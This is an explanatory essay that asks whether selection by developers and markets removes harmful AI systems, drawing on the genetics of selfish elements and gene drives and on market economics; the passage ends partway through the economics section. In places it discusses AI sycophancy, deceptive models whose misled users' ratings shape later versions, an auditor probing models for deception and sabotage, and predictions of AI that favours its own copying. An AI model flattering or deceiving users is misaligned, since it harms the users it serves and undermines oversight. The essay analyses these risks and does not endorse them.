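# Does selection among deployed AI systems weed out harmful ones or favor them?

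## Why expect harmful AI systems to disappear on their own?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots repeatedly build and test new versions, release a few and drop the rest. Customers then adopt some of the released products and abandon others. This is a form of selection, which is any process in which some variants last longer or leave more copies than others because of how they differ. Biologists developed the theory of selection to explain living things, but it does not depend on genes or cells, and scholars in other fields have applied it to firms, customs and software.

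The theory leads some people to hope that AI systems that hurt their users will disappear without anyone planning it. In biology, a mutation that weakens an animal usually stays rare because weak animals leave fewer offspring. But some genes spread through a population even though they lower the survival or fertility of the animals that carry them. AI systems could follow either pattern, depending on why people copy them and how closely those reasons track whether the systems benefit their users.

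The computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote in 2015 that a learned system that failed to do what people want "would be severely unfit and soon die out", while systems with even a slight edge in serving people would multiply. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote this passage in *The Selfish Machine?*. The writer Sarah Constantin has raised the same idea as a question, which Boudry reproduces in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. She reasons that if natural selection shaped human brains, then the whole human environment, including markets, shapes AI by determining which models stay in use. She asks how far it follows that people are by default selecting AI systems to be safe and friendly.

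The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems vary, and people copy the successful ones.
2. Harm to users makes people less likely to copy or keep a system.
3. The effect works fast enough to matter.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The argument depends mostly on the second, which is easy to accept too quickly because "harm" covers several different things. A chatbot harms its user when it talks a sick person out of seeing a doctor. It harms a third party when it writes a convincing fraudulent email. The user who requested the email is satisfied and has every reason to come back, while the victim has no say in whether the chatbot stays on the market. A chatbot damages its own prospects when it crashes, costs too much to run or embarrasses the company that sells it. Selection acts directly only on this last kind of harm. Harm to users or third parties affects selection only to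 the extent that it leads somebody to stop using, selling or copying the system.

Harm to users is therefore the fairest test of the argument that selection weeds out harmful systems, because users have a motive to leave and usually can. Systems that harm outsiders are less likely to be weeded out. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe races to the bottom on safety as extremely common in the history of industry. Companies could leave others to bear the harm from poor safety, and consumers found safety hard to judge, as AI users also do.

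Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a better outcome. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously, had the best safety results of the four companies they compare, and pulled ahead. Uber, with a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise moved more aggressively than Waymo, had worse results, lost its license and was heading for closure in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped to cause these failures. They may well be right, but four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, was still facing lawsuits and its fate was undecided. Regulators, not disappointed passengers, took away Cruise's license. Harm damaged these companies' prospects because people could see it, trace it to a particular company and stop that company from operating.

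### How selection removes a harmful mutation

Boudry and Friederich start from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must vary in form, physiology or behavior, different variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and the differences must pass at least partly from parents to offspring. Lewontin later restated the conditions more abstractly as variation, differential fitness and heredity, and in that form they apply to anything that leaves copies. Markets can meet them because products differ, customers buy some more than others, and new products descend from old ones.

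Heredity is the condition most easily overlooked. If the safety of a company's next chatbot had nothing to do with the safety of its last one, customers could abandon every harmful version and later versions would still be no safer, because they would not inherit the safety of the versions that survived.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) defines an organism's fitness as the rate at which its type reproduces. For an AI system, the equivalent is the rate at which people copy or keep it. Something can have high fitness and still be harmful, like a weed that ruins a farmer's field.

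A deleterious mutation is a genetic change that lowers the survival or reproduction of the organism carrying it. If carriers leave 1% fewer offspring than non-carriers, their share of the population shrinks a little each generation, without anyone having to identify the mutation or know what it does. Without new mutations, average fitness in such a population never falls, a result that Harris traces to the geneticist Ronald Fisher in 1930. But new mutations do arise, and most of those that affect fitness lower it, so the population settles where selection removes harmful mutations as fast as new ones appear.

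For a single gene in an animal that inherits two copies, one from each parent, geneticists write the balance as

q ≈ u / (hs)

Here q is the frequency of the harmful version among all copies of the gene, and u is the chance that a normal copy mutates into the harmful version in one generation. An animal with two harmful copies loses a fraction s of its fitness. An animal with just one suffers a share h of that loss, so it loses a fraction hs of its fitness.

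While the harmful version is rare, nearly every animal that carries it has only one copy. Selection therefore removes a fraction hs of the harmful copies each generation, which lowers their frequency by about hs × q. Mutation raises it by about u. The frequency stops changing when these amounts are equal, which gives the formula. With u = 0.00001 and hs = 0.01, the mutation stays at about 0.001, or 0.1% of copies, so selection keeps it rare but doesn't eliminate it.

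A steady stream of new faults can keep harm common even where selection works against it. In a population whose members carry one copy of each gene, which is a closer match for software than a population with two, the share of members with a harmful trait settles at about u/s. Here u is the fraction of new members that acquire the trait by mutation, and s is the fraction by which the trait reduces copying. With invented numbers, if one new AI version in a hundred picked up a harmful habit, and the habit reduced a version's copying by 10%, then about a tenth of all versions would have the habit at any time.

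Harmful mutations can also persist because their damage is hidden. If a single copy of a mutation does no damage at all (h = 0), the formula above no longer applies, and the mutation settles at a frequency of roughly the square root of u/s. At the same mutation rate, a mutation that kills every animal with two copies then persists at about 0.3%, three times the frequency of the mild mutation in the first example, because most of the animals that carry it have only one copy and are unharmed. Similarly, when a chatbot's advice is wrong in ways its users cannot check, they have no reason to leave, however bad the advice is.

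### How long it takes

The third premise is about speed, and here the arithmetic is discouraging. Take an asexual population, in which each parent copies itself whole, with two variants, one of them copied a fraction s less than the other in each generation. The ratio of the worse variant to the better one shrinks by a factor of (1 − s) every time. To fall from half the population to 1%, that ratio has to drop from 1:1 to 1:99, which takes

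t = ln 99 / −ln(1 − s)

generations. A variant with a 1% disadvantage needs about 457 generations. With a 10% disadvantage it needs about 44.

Bacteria that divide every half hour go through 457 generations in under ten days. Chatbots have gone through far fewer generations. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a few dozen released versions is a high estimate for any one developer since then. After thirty generations, a variant that started with half the population would still hold about 43% of it if it had a 1% disadvantage, and about 4% if it had a 10% disadvantage. For the variant to fall to 1% in that time, the harm would have to reduce its copying by about 14% in every generation.

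The calculation also assumes a large population in which success reflects the variants' own qualities. Boudry and Friederich, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, hold that the less success depends on a variant's own features, the less the process resembles textbook natural selection. A chatbot that comes preinstalled on a popular phone may beat a safer rival regardless of how either treats its users. With only a few large developers, such accidents can easily outweigh a small disadvantage.

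Released versions are only one way to count generations, however, because selection happens at many points in a chatbot's life. First, a company trains a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called parameters, to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and the training procedure favors settings that reduce errors. Second, people or other AI models score the network's answers, and the company uses reinforcement learning to make higher-scoring behavior more likely. Third, while this goes on, researchers compare designs, datasets and training methods and keep the ones that work. Fourth, staff test candidate versions for skill and safety before release and pick one. Fifth, people and businesses choose among the available chatbots and decide whether to keep paying. Sixth, the company reviews usage, complaints, ratings and revenue, decides what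 to carry into the next version, and retires the old one.

Several of these steps run much faster than the release schedule. Training alone involves a very large number of small adjustments. Eric Drexler, in 

*The Resource Frame*, from AI Prospects, adds that even failed intermediate states in training carry information that leads to better ones, whereas an organism that dies without offspring contributes nothing further. Engineers who find a fault can also correct it in every copy at once, without waiting for the faulty copies to be outcompeted. In this respect, AI development is closer to animal breeding than to evolution in the wild. Removing a harmful trait therefore need not take hundreds of generations, but how quickly it happens depends on somebody noticing the harm and wanting it gone. Drexler describes the standard for these choices as "perceived value", and a system can score well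 on that while doing damage.

If removing harmful AI systems is left to the market, it may happen late. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* expects safety to become critical to usefulness as AI systems act more on their own, but warns that markets and other human institutions adapt more slowly than the technology advances. Narayanan and Kapoor are generally optimistic about market forces, but they write in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that if a careless company is big enough, its eventual bankruptcy is little consolation for the damage it does first.

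### Has competition made AI safer?

The most direct evidence that harmful AI systems may disappear on their own comes from *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026). Rinehart argues that competition to release more capable models has also given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. The main example is Petri, an automated auditor in which one AI model leads the model under test through realistic conversations to draw out deception, sabotage, help with misuse, or sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth or their interests). A second model then scores the exchange. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, called the result an "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a number engineers can improve step by step.

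Misalignment scores on this audit fell sharply during 2025, and Rinehart reports significant progress at Google and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Boudry sees Rinehart's trend as expected while humans control which systems get copied, because when a model behaves deceptively, its developer retrains it and selects against the behavior in later releases.

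A large improvement within a year is good evidence that developers can remove bad behavior quickly once they can measure it, but weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart calls xAI, which competes in the same market, "a different story altogether". And the improvement came from engineers looking for faults, rather than from harmful systems disappearing on their own. Rinehart also sees no guarantee that the trend will hold as capabilities grow.

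The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, whom Boudry quotes, point out that a company may select for docility while the platforms that use its models select for engagement, virality or the ability to slip past filters. Boudry replies that this is still human choice, not blind evolution, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. That answers the fear that AI systems will evolve drives of their own, but it does little to support the second premise, because a product chosen for its power to keep people hooked can harm them and still sell well. Boudry even lists sycophancy among the results of the current pressure for helpful, obedient systems.

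Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* makes the narrower claim that how well a deployed model deceives people has no effect on its future copying. This holds for a model that nobody updates or replaces, but it is doubtful for a series of versions if the company trains each one on ratings from users whom the previous one misled.

Lewontin's conditions cannot settle the dispute because they are equally compatible with selection for honesty and for flattery. The AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* applies the same three conditions to AI and reaches the opposite conclusion from Domingos, predicting "selfish" systems that promote their own copying at the expense of human wellbeing. Its account of what gets copied differs only slightly from his, giving the advantage to "more useful-seeming models".

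## How can a gene spread while harming the organism that carries it?

The word "selfish" in that prediction comes from genetics. A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that increases its own transmission even when this harms its host, the organism that carries it. The word is a metaphor, since DNA has no aims. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, report that biologists long dismissed such elements as curiosities but have since found them in most groups of organisms.

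Animals and plants carry most chromosomes in pairs and pass on one of each pair at random, so an ordinary gene on only one of the two reaches half of the offspring. It can leave more copies only if its host leaves more offspring, which is why selection removes harmful mutations. A selfish element can spread despite harming its host if it reaches more than half of the offspring, which geneticists call drive, or if it multiplies within the host's DNA.

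### How selfish elements gain copies

Killer meiotic drivers are named after meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm, eggs and fungal spores. *Selfish migrants* (Runge, Kokko and Lindholm, 2022) explains that many of them combine a poison with an antidote. In a male with one copy of the driver, the poison reaches all of his developing sperm, but the antidote protects only those that inherited the driver. The rest die or swim badly, so nearly all of his offspring inherit the driver. He loses up to half of his working sperm, but males usually produce far more than they need, so a single mating may yield as many young as it would without the driver.

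Some meiotic drivers spread without killing anything. Female meiosis produces four cells, but only one becomes an egg, so a chromosome has an advantage if it ends up in the egg more often than chance predicts. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes a maize chromosome that moves rapidly toward the end of the cell where the egg forms. Plants with one copy pass it to 70% to 83% of their offspring.

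Transposable elements are sequences that move or copy themselves to new places in the host's DNA. Some are copied into RNA, which an enzyme turns back into DNA that inserts elsewhere. Others cut themselves out and reinsert, and they gain a copy when the cell repairs the gap by copying the intact sister chromosome. Either way, an element that began on one chromosome can end up on many. A parent with single copies on five chromosomes passes at least one of them to 31 out of every 32 offspring.

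Most insertions do little damage, but some break a gene that the host needs. Ågren and Clark mention insertions linked to human diseases, including cancer and haemophilia, and others that benefited the host. Transposable elements make up 30% to 80% of the DNA of many animals and plants. The Norway spruce has about as many genes as thale cress, a small weed, but roughly a hundred times as much DNA, largely because of these elements.

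Homing elements spread by being copied during DNA repair. A homing element encodes an enzyme that cuts one particular DNA sequence. The element sits in the middle of that sequence on its own chromosome, so the enzyme cannot recognize the sequence there. The matching chromosome lacks the element, so its sequence is intact and the enzyme cuts it. The cell repairs the break using the uncut chromosome as a template, which copies the element across. If the host inherited one copy, the repaired cells now have two. If this happens in the cells that form sperm or eggs, almost every offspring inherits the element.

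### How much harm a driver can do and still spread

Suppose that a population is steady in size, so that the average animal leaves two offspring, enough to replace itself and its mate. A gene present in one copy reaches one of the two on average, and its numbers hold level. A driver differs in two respects. It reaches a fraction k of the carrier's offspring instead of half, and it lowers the carrier's fitness from 1 to 1 − c, so that the carrier leaves 2(1 − c) offspring. While the driver is rare, nearly every carrier has just one copy and mates with a non-carrier. Each copy in this generation therefore leaves, on average,

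2k(1 − c)

copies in the next. The driver spreads when this number is greater than 1.

A driver that reaches 95% of offspring and reduces its carrier's fitness by 30% becomes a third more common every generation, because 2 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 1.33. A healthy animal with 100 offspring passes a given gene to 50 of them. The carrier has only 70 offspring, but 66 or 67 of them inherit the driver. With fair inheritance, the same gene would be an ordinary harmful mutation and fall to 70% of its former number each generation.

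Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, derive an equivalent condition, which they put in terms of gains and losses: the driver spreads if the extra offspring it reaches outnumber the offspring its host loses. Solving for the cost gives the most harm a driver can do and still spread when rare:

c < 1 − 1/(2k)

At k = 0.95, a driver can spread only if it reduces the host's fitness by less than about 47%. At k = 0.60 the limit is about 17%, and even a driver that reaches every offspring cannot spread if it reduces the host's fitness by more than half. So a selfish element can spread while doing a great deal of harm, but the harm still reduces its spread.

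The formula also shows why killing rivals is not always enough for a driver to spread. Suppose a driver in a fungus destroys every spore that lacks it, and the fungus makes no others to replace them. All surviving offspring then carry the driver (k = 1), but the host has lost half of its offspring (c = 0.5), and the two effects cancel. To spread when rare, such a driver needs the survivors to benefit from the deaths, for example by facing less competition for food. A male mammal that makes more sperm than it needs is a more favorable host.

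### Two natural drivers: the mouse *t* haplotype and Segregation Distorter

House mice carry one of the best-studied drivers, the *t* haplotype, a large block of linked genes on chromosome 17. Runge and colleagues put its age at about two million years. A male with one copy passes it to around 90% of his offspring, while a female with one copy passes it to about half of hers. Genes in the block disturb a protein that controls how sperm swim, but sperm that carry the *t* haplotype also have a variant of that protein that partly restores normal swimming. Presgraves and colleagues report that five inverted segments of chromosome stop the block from recombining with its normal counterpart, so the genes that disrupt swimming stay together with the variant that protects against them.

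Drive occurs only in males, so the *t* haplotype's growth rate is the average for the two sexes. If carrying one copy does no harm, the rate is 1.8 in males and 1.0 in females, or 1.4 overall, so the haplotype should spread fast when rare. It doesn't take over completely because two copies are harmful. With some versions, mice that inherit two copies die before birth. With others, the males survive but are sterile. As the haplotype becomes more common, carriers mate with each other more often, and more of its copies end up in mice that have two.

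If all embryos with two copies die and there are no other costs, the share of adults that carry the haplotype settles at

1 − √(1/k − 1)

where k is the fraction of offspring that inherit it from a carrier father. At k = 0.90 this gives two thirds of all adult mice. In the wild the actual share ranges from none to about 30%, according to Presgraves and colleagues.

Geneticists called this gap the *t* paradox, and Runge and colleagues report an explanation. Female mice often mate with several males, and when a carrier's sperm compete with those of a normal male, the carrier fathers only 11% to 19% of the young. At 15%, the *t* haplotype declines even when rare if more than about 63% of females mate with two males, assuming that no female mates with more than two and that carriers find mates as easily as other males do. Females mating with several males therefore limits the haplotype's spread,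 as does the damage that two copies do.

The *t* haplotype may also alter how mice behave. In a long-term field study and in experiments, Runge and Lindholm found that carriers were more likely than other mice to leave their birthplace. Runge and colleagues then simulated mouse populations in which the tendency to leave could evolve separately on the *t* and normal chromosomes. The tendency consistently rose on the *t* chromosome, most of all in crowded places. A carrier that moves away is less likely to mate with another carrier, and one that leaves a crowd faces fewer rivals. But moving is risky for the mouse, and in the simulations 30% of those that moved died.

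Segregation Distorter, a driver in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, works without an antidote. It includes a shortened duplicate of a normal gene. The duplicate's protein disables sperm that carry a sensitive version of Responder, a repetitive stretch of DNA. The driver's own chromosome has an insensitive version. A chromosome with both the driver and a sensitive Responder would disable the sperm that carried it, and Ågren and Clark note that nobody has found that combination in nature.

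They compare the result to a game of rock, paper, scissors. Chromosomes with the driver displace normal chromosomes that are sensitive to it. Normal chromosomes that are insensitive can then displace the driver, because they resist it without suffering its harmful effects. Where the driver has become rare, sensitive chromosomes can return if insensitivity itself reduces fitness. Genes elsewhere also affect the driver's spread. *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) discusses work by Chang and colleagues, who separated the two effects in a natural population. They found widespread suppressors, genes that disable a selfish element, and concluded that these were a major force limiting the driver's spread.

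### A gene drive that eliminated mosquito populations

The strongest evidence that drive can overcome severe harm comes from elements that people built. In *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (2018), Kyros Kyrou, Andrew Hammond and others at Imperial College London describe a homing element they engineered for *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that transmits malaria. The element uses CRISPR–Cas9, a gene-editing system in which a short guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to a chosen sequence. It targets a part of the gene *doublesex* that only females need. Males with one or two copies of the element develop normally. Females with two copies develop partly male bodies, cannot bite and lay no eggs.

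Males with one copy passed the element to 95.9% of their offspring and females to 99.4%. Even females with one copy were only about half as fertile as normal females, probably because the cutting enzyme was also active outside the cells that form eggs. With these measurements and no loss of fertility in males, the formula gives a growth factor of about 1.92 for males and 0.99 for females. The average is roughly 1.45 per generation, so the element should spread despite the harm to females.

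Kyrou and colleagues tested this in two cages. Each began with 300 normal females, 150 normal males and 150 males with one copy of the element, so 12.5% of the relevant chromosomes carried it. In one cage, every mosquito carried the element by generation 7, and generation 8 produced no eggs. In the other, the share of carriers stalled at 65% to 70% for several generations, then rose to 100% in generation 11. The population died out a generation later.

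Small cages don't reproduce much of a mosquito's life in the wild. In *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in cages about 300 times as large, where mosquitoes of different ages lived together, formed mating swarms and searched for food and resting places. They released the element into four populations, all of which died out 245 to 311 days later. The two untreated populations kept laying thousands of eggs.

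Someone tracking only egg counts would have seen little wrong until the element was almost everywhere. The element spread slowly for the first 100 to 150 days, and egg production fell clearly only after the element had reached more than 90% of the relevant chromosomes. The drop came late because the sterile females are those with two copies, and such females are scarce until the element is common.

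An earlier drive from the same line of research had failed. It targeted a different fertility gene and spread at first, but cells sometimes repaired the cut by rejoining the ends instead of copying the element. A few of these repairs changed the target enough to stop the enzyme from cutting it but left the gene working. Mosquitoes with such a change stayed fertile, and their descendants replaced the carriers. Kyrou and colleagues chose *doublesex* because its target sequence hardly varies in nature, which suggested that almost any change would ruin the gene. Both their team and Hammond's found altered targets in their cages, but none that could still produce the working female protein.

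That does not show what would happen in the wild. Kyrou and colleagues started each new generation with 650 eggs, and a wild population has far more mosquitoes in which a rare protective change could arise. They say they cannot call the target resistance-proof. In August 2026, Larracuente and colleagues still wrote of "if and when" anyone would release engineered selfish elements into the environment.

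### Why mating between unrelated hosts matters

Drive depends on sexual reproduction. When an organism copies itself whole, all of its offspring inherit all of its genes, so no gene can reach a larger share of them than any other. A harmful element's growth factor is then 1 − c, which is always below 1. The element can't move to another line of descent, and lines without it multiply faster.

Sexual reproduction lets a genetic element spread beyond the line of descent it harms. When a carrier mates with a non-carrier, the element gets into offspring that would otherwise have had a 50% chance of not inheriting it. Those offspring then mate with other non-carriers, so the element can keep spreading even though every family it enters does worse than before.

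In *Selfish DNA* (1980), Orgel and Crick proposed that much of the DNA of higher organisms had accumulated because it made additional copies of itself, and they supposed that most of it had little or no effect on the organism. Donal Hickey's *Selfish DNA: A sexually-transmitted nuclear parasite* (1982) used a mathematical model to show that transposable elements can spread even while doing major damage to their hosts. Under the condition for drive, an element that copies itself so thoroughly that every offspring of a carrier inherits it (k = 1) can spread if it reduces the host's fitness by less than half.

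Inbreeding hinders a driving gene in much the same way as asexual reproduction does. When close relatives mate, or an organism fertilizes itself, the two sex cells that join usually both carry the gene or both lack it, so the gene is rarely paired with a chromosome it could displace.

Goddard, Greig and Burt (2001), in *Outcrossed sex allows a selfish gene to invade yeast populations*, tested this by following a natural homing element of baker's yeast in six outcrossed populations, whose members mated with unrelated partners, and six inbred ones. The element's frequency rose from 0.21 to 0.55 in four generations in the outcrossed populations but did not change in the inbred ones.

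A simple model fitted the rise well. In this model 82% of the yeast came from outcrossing, and cells with one copy passed the element to 74% of their offspring. If p is the element's frequency, the increase in one generation is

0.82 × 2p(1 − p) × (0.74 − 0.50)

Here 2p(1 − p) is the share of outcrossed matings that bring together a chromosome with the element and one without, and 0.74 − 0.50 is the gain over fair inheritance. From p = 0.21 the formula gives about 0.28, 0.35, 0.44 and 0.54 in successive generations, close to what the experimenters saw. But this element was nearly harmless, with an effect on growth of less than 1%. The experiment therefore shows that outcrossing lets a driver spread but not how much harm the driver can do, for which the mosquito cages are better evidence.

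*Diverse mating phenotypes impact the spread of wtf meiotic drivers* points out that drivers should do badly in species that rarely outcross, yet they flourish in several such fungi, including fission yeast. The yeast's *wtf* drivers are poison-and-antidote killers, and individual strains carry several different ones. Outcrossing may be more common in these fungi than biologists assumed, or a little of it may be enough for drivers to spread.

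Selfish elements can also pass between species. Biologists call transmission from parent to offspring vertical and transmission between unrelated hosts horizontal. The best-known case of horizontal transmission is the P element, a transposable element that entered *Drosophila melanogaster* in the 20th century, probably from another species of fruit fly. It spread through the species worldwide within decades, and by the early 21st century it had also reached *Drosophila simulans*.

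Geneticists noticed the first of these invasions because laboratories had kept flies descended from ones caught before it. When males with the P element mate with females from these stocks, the element moves about unchecked in their offspring. The offspring can have broken chromosomes, high mutation rates and shrunken ovaries or testes, and many are sterile. The reverse cross doesn't cause these defects, because mothers with the P element usually pass to their eggs small RNA molecules that silence it.

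*Levels of P-element-induced hybrid dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans* (Paulouskaya, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) studied the second invasion while it was still recent. The study crossed females from 28 lines of flies from Georgia in the United States, founded in 2009, with males that carried active P elements. Between 20% and 93% of the daughters had defective ovaries, depending on the line. Some lines were already highly resistant, but they had no more of the silencing RNA than the others. At least some of this early resistance seems to have come from a mechanism that nobody has yet identified.

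Some selfish elements may persist because of horizontal transmission, or movement between species. Once every member of a species carries a homing element, its enzyme has nothing left to cut, so selection no longer favors a working enzyme and mutations gradually destroy it. Goddard and Burt (1999) surveyed 20 species of yeast for one such element and found working copies in some, broken copies in others and none in the rest. The element's family tree did not match that of the yeasts, which is strong evidence that it had moved between species.

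### Why other genes suppress drivers

Most organisms are in much better shape than they would be if selfish elements could spread as far as the formula allows. The biologist Egbert Leigh suggested a reason in 1971. A driver helps itself and the few genes that travel with it, but every other gene in the host loses when the host leaves fewer offspring. Selection therefore favors mutations that disable the driver, which can occur at any of those other genes. Leigh called this the parliament of genes because the majority tends to prevail.

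In Scott and West's model of this idea, a driver shifts some trait of the host, such as the ratio of sons to daughters, away from the value that is best for the host. A larger shift increases the driver's transmission but harms the host more. A suppressor on another chromosome switches the driver off but does a small amount of harm itself. This amount doesn't depend on the driver's strength, since silencing a harmful gene is no harder than silencing a mild one. The suppressor therefore spreads if the driver does more harm than the suppressor.

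In one of the paper's examples, suppressing the driver lowers the host's fitness by 15%, far above what the paper describes as realistic. A driver passed to up to about 63% of offspring then does too little harm to be worth suppressing, so it persists. Any stronger driver spreads at first, but then the suppressor spreads too. Once the suppressor is common, the driver loses its transmission advantage and disappears.

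More harmful drivers also disappear sooner. A suppressor spreads faster against a severe driver than against a mild one because each host it rescues gains more offspring. Yet stronger versions of a driver displace weaker ones until a further gain in transmission would reduce the host's offspring too much. This makes drivers harmful enough that selection favors suppressing them, and Scott and West conclude that drivers tend to evolve toward their own elimination.

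A suppressor must first arise by mutation, and until it does, the driver does its full damage. Scott and West estimate that if a fraction θ of the genes benefits from the shift a driver causes, and each gene is equally likely to produce a new driver or a new suppressor, the shift averages θ/(1 − θ) of the driver's full strength over time. For genes that would gain from an excess of daughters in humans, they put θ at about 0.04, which gives an average of about 4%. This is an average over waves in which the shift is sometimes total and sometimes absent.

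*Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes how, in the past few decades, an X chromosome driver called *Paris* spread out of southeast Africa through the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*. Males that carry it have mostly daughters, so the populations it reached soon had far too few males. Suppressors followed within years and restored the sex ratio in one place after another. Another driver in the same species has a suppressor that is a copy of the driver gene. RNA from this copy leads the cell to destroy the driver's messenger RNA, with almost no harm to the fly.

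People can build suppressors too. *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* (2024) describes mosquitoes with an added gene for a protein that blocks the cutting enzyme. In cages, these mosquitoes stopped the *doublesex* drive from spreading as it otherwise would.

Scott and West's model, however, excludes drivers that disable rival sperm without shifting a trait of the host, such as Segregation Distorter. Chang and colleagues found that such a driver can still face suppressors, but the model's reassuring numbers may not apply to it.

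Some drivers have also lasted far longer than the theory suggests. The fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* has a driving X chromosome, called SR, that is more than a million years old. Males with SR have only daughters. Price and colleagues know of no suppressor, although large studies in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s should have found one. SR makes up as much as 30% of X chromosomes near the US-Mexico border but is absent in Canada, and this gradient has hardly changed since the 1930s.

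Harm to its carriers seems to keep SR from taking over. Females with two copies have fewer than half as many offspring as other females. Males with SR make fewer sperm and do badly when females mate with several males, which happens more often in the north, where SR is rare. Price and colleagues speculate that SR is hard to suppress because it has already outlasted a long series of suppressors. It is in a part of the chromosome with more than 2,100 genes that rarely recombine, and the changes that overcame each suppressor may have accumulated there.

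The *wtf* drivers of fission yeast are older still. The Stowers Institute, whose researchers helped study them, reports that this family of genes has survived for more than 100 million years, ten times longer than any other known meiotic driver. *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* (Edvalson and Larracuente, 2025) describes the family as rapidly evolving, with some copies that have lost the poison but kept the antidote, and now act as suppressors.

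Nobody knows what proportion of drivers end up suppressed. As Presgraves and colleagues explain, a driver is easy to miss if it is weak, if suppressors have silenced it, or if every member of the species has it. Geneticists often discover suppressed drivers only when they cross two populations and the offspring inherit the driver without its suppressor. Strong drivers with visible effects, such as all-female broods, are overrepresented among the known cases.

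### Can a species evolve to extinction?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Read the Sequences' *Evolving to Extinction* that nothing in selection on genes protects the species as a whole. His main example is a gene on the male sex chromosome of some mice that causes carriers to have only sons, all of whom carry it. A chromosome with this gene leaves twice as many copies as a normal male chromosome, however scarce females become. If nothing stopped it from spreading, the mice would run out of females.

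Suppose one male in a thousand has such a Y chromosome and it does him no other harm. The ratio of driving to normal Y chromosomes doubles each generation. After ten generations about half of all males have the driving Y, and after seventeen more than 99% do, so fewer than one newborn in a hundred is female. The biologist W. D. Hamilton modeled a case like this in 1967. Gershenson, a Russian geneticist, had already warned in 1928 that a driving X chromosome, which leaves too few males, could destroy a population.

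The biology of the mouse example is wrong, though. The natural driver that best fits the description, the *t* haplotype, is on chromosome 17, which is not a sex chromosome, and carriers have sons and daughters in normal numbers. Geneticists have now engineered mice with a distorted sex ratio. Larracuente and colleagues describe how Bauer's team inserted one component of the *t* haplotype into the X or the Y chromosome and got litters with a large excess of one sex.

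Yudkowsky also mentions speculation that the driver stays rare because groups of mice that have too much of it die out. Runge and colleagues attribute the rarity of the *t* haplotype mainly to the death or sterility of mice with two copies and to the poor performance of carriers' sperm. Both effects work within a single population, without any groups dying out. Yudkowsky's account of the P element's rapid spread is well supported. He puts the share of transposable elements in maize DNA at about 50%, which looks low compared with the 95% that Paulouskaya and colleagues cite.

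Experiments support the essay's main claim better than its example does. SR has driven laboratory populations of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* to extinction, and the *doublesex* drive eliminated all six caged mosquito populations that received it in the two studies. In the fly experiments, populations whose females mated with several males were less likely to die out. Cages also have no immigrants, but in nature, flies or mosquitoes without the driver could move into places where it had wiped out the local population.

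Ågren and Clark say that selfish elements can in principle drive a wild species extinct. The evidence is hard to interpret, because a species that died out this way would have left no living carriers for geneticists to study. The natural drivers they can observe are the ones that suppressors, harm to their carriers or the mating habits of their hosts have so far stopped from causing extinction.

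## Have harmful technologies disappeared in the past?

Some older technologies harmed people for decades and still made money for the companies that sold them.

### What markets select for

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that profit determines which firms survive, whatever their owners intended or understood. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where the traffic will soon be, although none of the travelers planned it.

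In this theory, a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals. If every airline skimped on maintenance, some would still make money. Luck matters too. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So a company's long life is weak evidence that it does anything well.

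Milton Friedman used the idea of selection in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* to defend the assumption that firms act as if they maximize profits. But *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews later models in which inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. As some firms grow and others shrink, prices change, and so does the ranking of firms by profit.

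Customers can learn less from Alchian's theory than it may seem, because his test is whether a firm makes a profit. A firm that profits by misleading customers passes just as well as one that profits by selling them something that benefits them.

### How a harmful product can win

Bad products can drive out good ones when buyers cannot judge quality. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, gave the example of used cars, whose owners know their faults while buyers do not. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same happens at any other price, so the market collapses even though every car is worth more to a buyer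 than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that dishonest dealing tends to drive out honest dealing. Merchants who can recognize good cars and guarantee them can make money by solving this problem.

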